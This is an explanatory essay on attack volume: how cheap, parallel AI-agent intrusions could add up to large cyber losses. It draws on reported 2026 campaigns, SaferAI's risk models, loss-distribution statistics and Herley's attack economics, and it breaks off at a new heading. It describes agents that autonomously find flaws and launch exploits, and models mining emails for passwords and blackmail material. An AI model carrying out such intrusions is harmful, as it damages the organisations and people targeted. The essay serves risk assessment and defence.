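# Attack volume: how many cheap, parallel AI intrusions could add up to large-scale cyber harm

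## Intrusions, AI agents and two routes to large-scale harm

An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computer systems. Criminals break in mostly to steal or extort, and governments mostly to spy. Until recently, only skilled people could do the parts of this work that need judgement, so their supply limited how many organisations could face a serious attack at once. AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools, loosen that limit. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a state-sponsored group that used such agents against about thirty organisations. By October 2026, a single criminal was targeting more than a thousand organisations.

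Attack volume is the number of attempted intrusions, or of successful ones, in a given period. The argument about it is roughly that enough unremarkable intrusions can do as much damage as one spectacular intrusion, so anyone who asks only whether an AI system could carry out the spectacular one overlooks part of the danger.

### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides an attack into survey, delivery, breach and "affect". The same process can be described more plainly in five steps. First, the attacker chooses a target. Second, they look for a weakness, which may be a software fault, a feature open to misuse or an employee with a guessable password. Third, they use that weakness to get into a machine or an account. This first access is often of little use (it may be one warehouse clerk's account,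 say), so the fourth step is to gain wider control by moving to other machines and to accounts with more rights. Attackers often seek domain administrator access, which is control of the account system that governs most computers in an organisation's network. Fifth, they steal data or do damage, for instance by copying customer records or by locking a company's files and demanding payment. Some attackers skip the fourth step because the first machine already holds what they want.

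Most intrusion attempts stop early. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found hackers' control panels exposed on the internet and watched the attacks in progress. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that one Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into a little over 100. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives slightly different figures from the same research, attributing 1,139 of 1,269 attack projects to that hacker and putting the average success rate at about 10%. By either count, around nine attempts in ten never got past the third step.

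Several of the successful intrusions seem to have stopped soon after the break-in. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the hack had reached a standalone site containing only product support information. Deere, which makes farm machinery, had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive data. Companies have reasons to play down breaches, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

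*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a less direct view of a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 69% had used the company's models to develop malware and other tools, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used them to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. These figures reflect what people asked a model to do. Some may have done the later steps by hand and others may never have attacked anybody, so the 6.5% is a poor guide to how many intrusions reach that stage.

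Ordinary attacks are nonetheless very common. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (DSIT and Home Office, 2025), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind in the previous twelve months, which comes to about 612,000 firms. This figure includes unsuccessful attacks.

### Agents, parallel copies and tokens

The programmer Willison (2026) describes AI agents as language models that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. In an agent, the surrounding software runs any command the model writes and returns the result as new text, and the model responds with the next command. The loop needs no human input between steps and can run for a long time. Successful intrusions in the October campaign typically took about 23 hours.

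An attacker can add a second agent by opening another session with the same model. The new agent needs no training and is available as soon as somebody pays for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its model Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose lead agent split the work among many subagents running in parallel. Using several copies on one target like this mostly makes a single attempt faster, while giving each copy its own target increases the number of attempts.

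The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of attack volume. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation with 44 agents that put at least 19 organisations through the same process in October 2026. Willison quotes Boris Mann as saying that "11 AI agents" means about as much as eleven browser tabs.

Providers charge for this work by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word fragment, because a model needs more computing to read and write more text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of one of the strongest public models of late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

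An agent reads far more than it writes because the model rereads the record of the whole session at every step. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The final record is 200,000 tokens long, but over the session the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens, which would cost about $160 at the full price. Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed and stored, $0.20 per million tokens in this case, so the repeated reading costs about $4. The new text adds a few dollars more. This estimate uses Fable as a high-end reference point. Anthropic found no use of Fable in the cyber operations it investigated, which ran on other Claude models.

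### One great loss or many ordinary ones

Cyberattacks can cause large-scale harm through a single difficult operation against a critical target, such as an electricity grid, or through a great many ordinary intrusions whose losses accumulate. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* covers both routes. It puts the present cost of cyberattacks and security at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and also warns that AI may greatly reduce the effort needed for one devastating attack on infrastructure.

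Two hypothetical cases show how many small intrusions could do as much damage as one large one. In the first, a skilled team spends eight months getting into the control systems of a regional power company and causes a blackout that costs $500 million. In the second, someone uses AI agents to attack 10,000 small and medium-sized firms, and the agents get into 1,000. Nothing further happens at 800 of these. Another 190 lose $1 million each, and the remaining ten, which hold other companies' data, lose $31 million each. These 200 firms lose $500 million in total.

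The totals match, but defence would affect the two cases very differently. One alert engineer at the power company could have prevented the entire first loss, whereas one at any of the 10,000 firms would protect only that firm, which would most likely have lost nothing anyway. Much of the second total also comes from ten victims whom the attacker may not have chosen in advance.

Whether the second case is considered a catastrophe depends on how the harm is counted. It exceeds a severity threshold (the amount of harm above which a company's framework or a law treats a risk as severe) only if the thousand intrusions count as one event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant commented that attacks involving AI already far exceed $20 billion a year worldwide, a level the participant treated as catastrophic. The comment includes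 no calculation, so the figure is weak as an estimate, but it shows how harm can be added up over a whole year and across all victims. The same attacks might never exceed the threshold if each incident were counted separately.

The second route can lead to a catastrophe that nobody intended. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) model a criminal who wants the largest total profit across many victims, not the most damage to any one of them. Such a criminal can fail often and still break even. If an attempt costs $4 and a success brings in $400, one success in a hundred attempts is enough. The criminal's profit doesn't measure the victims' losses, however. A company may spend far more on recovery than the criminal earns, or lose almost nothing in an intrusion that was quite profitable.

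### Volume, speed, autonomy and sophistication

Accounts of AI-run attacks often mix up properties that can vary independently. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) list speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and argue that agents need to excel in only one of the four to be useful. Their "scale" is close to attack volume.

Speed, meaning how fast a single intrusion moves, adds to volume only when the attacker uses the time saved to attack more targets. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, but that was only one victim. A better example of volume is a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days by repeating a method that had worked once. The criminal was after a Claude model that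 Anthropic had not yet released, and never got it.

Autonomy is the share of the work that agents do without a person. In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google's threat researchers had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use. By November they had seen one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server whose agents found flaws in web software, wrote the attacks and launched them with no human involved. The autonomy of such a system does not determine how many websites it attacks, which could be five or five thousand. Gulf News' *Hackers are using AI agents to breach companies in just hours* also reports Anthropic's caution that more autonomy does not automatically mean more damage.

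Attack volume can also rise while people stay in charge. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that evaluates the offensive abilities of AI models, criticizes early evaluations for testing whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone, which obscured progress on the individual steps that used to slow attackers down. A human operator who gets through those steps faster can take on more targets.

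Finally, sophistication is the difficulty of the methods. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who, from January 2026, got into more than 600 firewalls, devices that filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. The campaign used no software flaws, old or new, because the firewalls had weak passwords and were reachable from outside. The Chinese-speaking group that used subagents targeted only about fifty organisations, although one of its research programmes found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

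### The argument in three steps

The argument that attack volume is itself a danger depends on three claims: attempts have become cheap, many can run at once, and enough of them cause losses to make the total large. Because these factors multiply, the total stays small if any one claim is badly wrong.

The October campaign is the obvious example for the first claim. Fagerland put its token bill at roughly $5,000, or about $4 per attempt. Google's researchers, however, told Help Net Security that the cost of premium models and computing is one of the main barriers for attackers. Both can be true, because many attackers do without premium models and others steal access to them. Symantec's researchers point out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that running a model always costs somebody money. When access is stolen, the attack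 is cheap only for the attacker, and the victim is billed for the model's use. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, according to Help Net Security.

On the second claim, Gulf News reports Anthropic's observation that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. The number of operators may be growing too. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that AI separates the ability to attack from the skill that attacks used to require, which lets in people who could never have done this before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines both effects in one ratio:

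Volume uplift = (attempts with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts without AI × actors without AI)

If AI triples the attempts that each actor makes and doubles the number of actors, attack volume rises sixfold. The paper's models show the largest increases for phishing (fraudulent messages) and data breaches, and a fall in volume for espionage by the most capable attackers. These are model outputs rather than counts of real attacks, but they give reason to doubt that AI raises the volume of every kind of attack. Google's researchers also find that current agent tools trade stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Even so, Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reported in October 2026 that the number and pace of attacks were starting to overwhelm the firms that companies call in after a breach.

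The third claim is the least settled. Some campaigns do end in loss. The Business Times mentions one in September 2026 in which agents breached 25 companies and the thieves stole at least 600,000 credit card records. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, argues that AI does not yet create access where basic security is sound. If that is right, the number of badly defended organisations limits how many intrusions can succeed, however many attempts attackers can afford. Fagerland's observations suggest that this limit is not very firm. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company and, after hours of trial and error, reported a way in through one of them.

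## How many small losses add up

The usual way to estimate the harm from many intrusions is to multiply four factors:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, some much worse than others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this formula to nine kinds of attack. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere published the study in December 2025.

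### A worked example

The study's most detailed example concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million to spend, the third level on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the best-resourced state operations. They work as affiliates, which means that they use a larger gang's ransomware and give the gang about 20% of each ransom. Their targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without any help from AI, the calculation is:

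10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 2,000 attempts and 128 successes. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by multiplying rough shares. They start with about 700 affiliates worldwide and assume that about 200 are groups of this size. Of those, they keep the 40% that target smaller companies, then the 40% of the remainder that both steal and lock data, then the 29% of that remainder that get in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, and their range is 1 to 40.

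The authors had three estimates for the number of attempts. A ten-person group has the working hours for about 150 a year. Working backwards from known successes gives 350, and assuming that a group needs one ransom a month to stay motivated gives 400. The authors settled on 200, but this may be too low. The two higher estimates assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, and they would rise to roughly 550 and 625 with the 6.4% success rate that the authors calculate elsewhere in the model.

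The 6.4% is the product of nine estimated probabilities, one for each stage of an attack, assuming the previous stage succeeded. The estimates start at 60% for getting in and end at 80% for the final damage, and none is below 50%. Small improvements at every stage therefore have a large combined effect. If AI raised each probability by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, say), attacks would succeed more than twice as often.

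Success here means a completed extortion attack, not just an intrusion. If 60% of the 2,000 attempts get in, only 128 of the resulting 1,200 intrusions succeed at every later stage. The average loss per intrusion is then about $85,000. Multiplying the number of intrusions by the cost of a completed ransomware attack would overstate the harm about ninefold.

Recovery costs, such as downtime, staff time and equipment, make up about $650,000 of the $0.8 million. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average because about 70% of victims don't pay. On these numbers, the ten groups collect about $21 million a year and their victims lose almost five times as much.

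### Estimating what AI adds

The nine models cover attacks ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. Each model compares three situations: attackers without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that can solve all the tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

No data show how many extra attacks follow from a given benchmark score, so experts were asked to estimate it. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached, nine took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, recommends asking for these four answers to reduce overconfidence.

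One round of this for a single model took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own post about the work. The nine experts therefore covered only the ransomware example, and simulated experts covered the other eight models. The simulated experts were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five professional profiles, such as malware analyst or network defender.

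A computer then combines the answers by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many thousands of times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible annual losses.

In the ransomware example, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their counts and dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. In places, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Attack volume is a count, so the volume results for the other eight models rely on the kind of estimate where simulated and human experts differed most.

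Murray and colleagues look at three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it. Efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the probability of success. Target uplift, for which they have no formula, is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. With the AI of October 2025, the probability of success rose in seven of their nine models. In the ransomware models, more groups attacked small companies but the number attacking large ones hardly changed, so there was no clear sign of target uplift.

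The volume results fit poorly with the argument that agents multiply attacks. Volume generally rose, but the number of attempts per actor was not the main source of change in any of the nine models. In the ransomware example, the simulated experts' most likely value rose from 200 attempts a year to only 215 with October 2025 AI, and to 250 with the hypothetical system. They reasoned that more attacks raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. The number of groups rose from 10 to 12 and then to 18.

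Some of the human experts expected AI to take over the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws, which would free a group to carry out many more attacks. Others doubted that a criminal group would want to attract so much attention. They also mentioned that newcomers may need money as well as skill. The ransomware gang LockBit, for example, asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

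The October 2026 campaign suggests that these estimates were too low, at least for criminals who work alone. One hacker accounted for 1,139 attack projects, while the simulated experts' 95th percentile for a ten-person group was about 710 attempts a year, even with the hypothetical system. The comparison is loose because the study counts an attempt only when a group attacks a system it already believes to be vulnerable, and many of the hacker's projects may never have got that far.

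No other factor dominates either. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor can be assigned a share of the overall change. For example, if AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the success rate, attempts would account for a third of the change and the success rate for two thirds. These shares vary so much across the nine models that a factor can be crucial in one and negligible, or even negative, in another.

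SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware example with October 2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates of annual loss run from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to about $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. SaferAI has also not yet checked the models against real incidents.

The AI in the study is out of date as well. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports on measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since done better than projected. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, the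 length would grow about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

### Why the average misleads

Cyber losses vary too much in size for an average to be a good basis for predicting the total. In the hypothetical campaign whose 1,000 intrusions cost $500 million, the average loss is $500,000, but no victim lost that amount, and ten victims lost $31 million each, which together makes up 62% of the total. A researcher who examined 100 of these intrusions at random would have about one chance in three of missing all ten, and would then estimate the average at roughly $190,000.

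It is hard to judge the campaigns of 2026 from the few victims who have spoken publicly. Reports of little damage from the first five or ten are roughly what we would expect whether the whole campaign was harmless or very costly.

Real losses are at least as uneven as the hypothetical ones. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) presents data on 719 malicious data breaches. The mean loss is about 47 times the median, even without counting breaches that caused no loss. The standard deviation is 7.5 times the mean, so even with 719 cases, the conventional 95% margin of error around the mean is more than half of the mean.

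The tail index, α, measures how quickly large losses become rare. In the simplest heavy-tailed distribution, the Pareto distribution, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α). *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites earlier studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds more to the average than the range below it, and the mean is infinite. If an analyst kept collecting cases from such a distribution, their average would jump with each new record loss and never converge.

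If α is that low, attack volume matters more than it does in the simple formula. For α below 1, the typical total of n losses grows as n^(1/α), which is faster than n. At α = 0.65, ten times as many intrusions would typically cause about 35 times as much harm, because each additional intrusion is another chance of an enormous loss.

Actual losses have limits, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) takes this into account. It finds that breaches of US firms by hackers have become increasingly heavy-tailed, but that a Pareto distribution with an upper limit and a lognormal distribution, both of which have a finite mean, describe them well. A finite mean seems more realistic than an infinite one, and it implies that total losses can't keep growing faster than the number of breaches indefinitely. The mean is still hard to estimate, because a limit far above any loss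 in the data leaves the average nearly as unstable as it would be with no limit.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work. They expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, and say that experts struggle to account for rare catastrophes when giving a central value and a range. Their ransom figure shows how much the tail can matter. They took a typical payment of $106,000 from a survey by the security company Sophos and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. Without this adjustment, the ransom part of the loss would have been about a fifth as large. They suggest that the probability of harm exceeding a given amount may be more useful to decision-makers.

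### Losses that happen together

The probability of a very large total also depends on whether the losses occur together. Bad luck at one company tends to be offset by good luck at another when victims have nothing in common, but a shared weakness, such as a flaw in the print-management software PaperCut, can expose many of them to losses at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines as the possibility that one underlying cause produces correlated losses across many policyholders. Researchers often model it with a common risk factor. In Böhme's 2005 model, described in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), this factor is a vulnerability shared by a whole group of insured firms.

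The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. For n intrusions, let σ be the standard deviation of each loss and ρ the correlation between the losses of any two victims. Then:

Variance of the total = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The term without ρ, nσ², is the sum of the individual variances. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of victims adds another ρσ². With 1,000 victims there are 999,000 such pairs, so even a weak correlation can add more to the total variance than nσ² does.

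Suppose that 1,000 intrusions cause an average loss of $100,000 each, with a standard deviation of $300,000. The expected total is $100 million whatever the correlation (ρ) between any two losses. If the losses are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the total is about $9.5 million, so the total will nearly always be close to $100 million. The standard deviation rises to $31 million at ρ = 0.01 and to $95 million at ρ = 0.1, which is almost as large as the expected total.

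Even a correlation of 0.1 between losses can mean that the thousand intrusions cost about $68 million in nine campaigns out of ten and about $385 million in the tenth, when the attackers happen to find a weakness that exposes everybody's backups. The average is still $100 million, but the chance of crossing a severity threshold of $300 million is one in ten. If the losses were independent, that threshold would be 21 standard deviations above the average.

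Greater volume does not remove this uncertainty when losses are correlated. With ρ = 0.1 in this example, the standard deviation never falls below about 95% of the total, even for a million intrusions. If the losses were independent, it would keep shrinking relative to the total as n grew, which is why insurers like large numbers of unrelated customers.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. The right value depends on how much the victims have in common, but it is unlikely to be negative. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites a 2006 study by Böhme and Kataria according to which cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated, and adds that negative correlation is rare and hard to justify. Assuming independence therefore probably understates the chance of extreme totals. AI agents may increase the correlation, since a thousand copies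 of the same model will probably be good at attacking the same kinds of system. The formula also assumes a finite variance. If the tail index is below 2 and losses have no upper limit, the variance is infinite, and the risk of an extreme total is greater than any standard deviation would suggest.

Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves, are the extreme case of correlated loss, and past worms did much of their damage through a single flaw that many machines shared. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts how the risk would change if AI able to produce such attacks became widely available. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold,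 to tens of billions of dollars.

### Whether the factors are independent

In the harm formula, ten times as many attempts cause ten times the harm if the other factors stay the same. A commenter called Fabien argued under SaferAI's post that those factors may change. Attackers may already have used up the easiest targets, and defenders who lose a lot of money will improve their defences, so extra attempts should do less and less harm. But Fabien also said that the number of attacks may shoot up once a type of attack proves very profitable.

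SaferAI's team largely agreed. They called independence "a limiting assumption" and thought the biggest drawback for now was probably that their models are static. Statistical methods can link the factors, but each link requires experts to guess another number, and the team was unsure whether bad guesses would be better than none. The models already capture some dependence, because the same AI capabilities affect all the main factors. Each sampling round also uses a single expert's answers, so a pessimistic expert's answers are not mixed with an optimistic expert's.

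The strength of the objection depends on why returns fall. Suppose attackers in the ransomware example make 20,000 attempts instead of 2,000, and the 18,000 new ones go to tougher and poorer targets, where only 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $300,000. The new attempts add 360 successes and $108 million in harm. A tenfold rise in volume therefore roughly doubles total harm, to $210 million. The average success rate drops from 6.4% to 2.4% and the average loss from $800,000 to about $430,000, but the original victims still lose as much as before. When returns fall only because attackers have moved on to worse targets, total harm may grow more slowly as attempts increase, but it doesn't shrink.

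A response by defenders is different because it can also protect the original victims. If the increase in attempts led companies to fix their systems so quickly that the success rate fell to 0.5% everywhere, 20,000 attempts would produce 100 successes. At $0.8 million each, the total loss would be $80 million, less than before. The total falls only if the success rate multiplied by the loss per success drops by a larger factor than attempts rise. For a tenfold increase in attempts, that means a drop of more than 90%, which seems unlikely to happen soon at small companies that are slow to install updates.

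Fabien would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, as the worm survey did, and let them account for all these reactions themselves. The SaferAI team replied that experts asked such a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, which the organisers chose. That is a fair criticism of the $102 million figure, because its four factors can each look reasonable even if the assumption connecting them is wrong. The team would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has so far lacked the time and money.

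It is not yet clear from the campaigns of 2026 how strongly returns fall as attackers try more targets. About 10% of the October hacker's attempts got in, compared with 60% in the ransomware example. The rate may be lower because attacking more than a thousand sites means including worse targets. It could equally be lower because the ransomware groups attack only systems that their scans have shown to be vulnerable.

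## Why attackers had to choose between many targets and hard ones

For most of the internet's history, an attacker could send something crude to millions of people or put real work into a few victims, but could rarely do both. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attributes this to how an attacker's costs grow with the number of targets. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users came to harm each year, even though many of them neglected basic precautions.

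### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which need separate effort for each target. Spam is the standard scalable attack. Once the equipment is in place, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets, C(2N) is much less than 2C(N) for a scalable attack and equal to 2C(N) for a targeted one. Income follows the same formula for both:

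Income = number of targets × success rate × average value of a success

Doubling the number of targets doubles income for both scalable and targeted attackers, but it also doubles the targeted attacker's costs. In a talk covered by Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Herley said the sensible policy for the scalable attacker is to "attack everyone as often as possible".

One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it just broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget, spending an hour on each victim at the US minimum wage, could reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. Better messages can't make up that difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many. The spammer has no reason to personalise either. Each email earns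 $0.000008 on average, so a 4.5-fold improvement would add less than $0.00003 per email, which is less than any human effort would cost.

The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average. If a scalable attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and the targeted attacker's victims are worth 1,000 times as much each, the targeted attacker's success rate must be more than ten times as high to earn more. Targeting is profitable only when a few people hold most of the value and an outsider can tell who they are. Wealth meets these conditions fairly well, since fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. But that concentration also means that nearly everybody else isn't worth an hour of a criminal's time, even if their password is weak.

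Scalable attacks also lower the price of what they steal by flooding the market with passwords and hijacked computers. A targeted attacker who steals the same things then earns less for each one, though an hour of work still costs the same.

### When an attack pays

Florêncio and Herley developed this answer further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), arguing that an attacker who targets a whole population has to make money on average, not just in the cases that work. Security advice often overlooks this and assumes that an attacker will find a user's weakest point, so that one bad habit is enough to get somebody robbed. Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, but they escape because finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

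Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, turns this into a condition: the average gain over all attacks, failures included, must exceed the average cost. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success brings in G after the expense of turning access into money. Then n attempts cost nc and bring in npG on average, for an expected profit of n(pG − c). The attack pays if:

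p × G > c, or equivalently G > c/p

If a skilled criminal spends $10,000 worth of labour on each organisation and gets into one in five, each success has to bring in more than $50,000 to make a profit. For an AI agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in fifty, the break-even point is $1,000. The table applies both sets of invented numbers to three groups of organisations.

| Organisations | Number | Payoff per success | Expected profit per attempt, skilled person | Expected profit per attempt, agent |
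|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | $500,000 | $90,000 | $9,980 |
| Medium | 2,000 | $20,000 | −$6,000 | $380 |
| Small | 50,000 | $2,000 | −$9,600 | $20 |

The agent is ten times worse at breaking in, but it makes 52,000 more organisations worth attacking. One attempt on every small organisation would cost $1 million and produce 1,000 successful intrusions, worth $2 million in total. Large organisations are no safer, because they are still well worth a skilled person's time.

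The profit from attacking small organisations is fragile, though. Attackers would lose money if an attempt cost $50 instead of $20, or if better security cut the agent's success rate from 2% to below 1%. Small firms therefore don't have to become very secure to stop being worth attacking, at least for attackers who are after money.

Herley's later paper adds the problem of deciding whom to attack. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find an outward sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Such a strong sign is hard to find. By Herley's figures, even mammograms, after decades of research, are only about 14 times more likely to come back positive for a woman with cancer than for one without it.

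Cheap attempts make this problem much smaller. If a success is worth $200,000, an attacker who spends $10,000 per attempt needs one success in 20 to break even, but one who spends $20 needs only one in 10,000. At $20, the attacker could break even by choosing targets at random. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", and in this example it barely limits the attacker.

### Breadth and depth together

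In May 2025, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would let criminals attack widely and tailor each attack as well. They start from what they call a toy model:

Value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Here the attacker does most of the work once, at the start, and reuses it against every victim. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, because a flaw in a program with 10 million users does not take 1,000 times as much work to find as one in a program with 10,000. They also treat all their victims alike, usually with ransomware, because working out what each victim would pay most for takes time. A model that finds flaws cheaply makes obscure software worth attacking, and a model that reads a victim's files can adjust the demand to that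 victim.

Carlini and colleagues tried both. For the first, they had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, for $270. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, including three serious ones. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find, and they thought an attacker would be unlikely to profit from that with so few users per extension.

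For the second, they used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, as a stand-in for the contents of hacked computers. An existing search tool went through all of them for $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its results correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct, but even the most cost-efficient models cost $60 to $100. By the researchers' calculation, the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than about $0.40. (People send fewer passwords by email now, so the same search would probably find less in a modern inbox.)

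Finding material for blackmail was harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails together and described the people they wrote to. It correctly inferred from hints across many messages that one married employee was having an affair with a colleague. No other model could do this reliably, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Carlini and colleagues concluded that their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". The experiment also does not show how many people have such a secret and would pay to keep it.

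These results describe the models of early 2025. The browser-extension test stopped at bug reports because those models could not yet build working attacks. By November 2026, agents were building them on their own. Models of a given ability have also become much cheaper. A tenfold fall in price would bring the blackmail search down to a few dollars per employee, and the October 2026 hacker paid about $4 for each attempt on an organisation.

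The $4 is not much less than what Herley's targeted attacker spent per victim, which was about $7.25 for an hour's work at the minimum wage. But the money now buys much more skill. It bought one hour of unskilled work in 2010 and, in the October campaign, an agent that could keep working on a company's systems for most of a day. The targets have also changed, from individual email users to organisations with far more to steal.

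These are still targeted attacks by Herley's definition, because a thousand more attempts cost another $4,000 or so. An attempt costs about 500,000 times as much as one of the spammer's emails, so agents are a long way from making it worthwhile to break into everybody. Herley's view is that personalising mass attacks doesn't pay. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests this may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalising. This is plausible, since $0.00003 was never enough to pay a person but may pay for a few words from a cheap model. But the suggestion is a passing, untested remark in a paper about electronic voting.

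Irregular uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the older situation in which the supply of skilled people limited the number of serious attacks. Many companies still plan their security around it. A software company with 50 employees could feel fairly safe even with mediocre defences, because anybody good enough to break in had richer targets. Large companies also benefited, because they could plan for a small number of serious attempts. If expertise becomes less scarce, smaller organisations become worth attacking and larger ones face attackers who can probe more of their systems. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a paper on the risks to German and other mid-sized firms, makes the same point about small companies.

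The evidence for a shift towards smaller victims is weaker than the argument for it. Irregular relies on tests in which models solved problems that used to need an expert, such as forging signatures that a flawed verification service would accept. Those tests show that skill is becoming less scarce, but they don't show whom criminals will use it against. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* supports such a shift for ransomware. In its models of attacks on infrastructure by better-resourced groups, however, the number of attackers rises more for large targets than for small ones, although successful attacks still rise more among the small ones. Easier access to expertise may well move some attackers towards smaller targets and others towards larger ones.

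### The objection that volume is old

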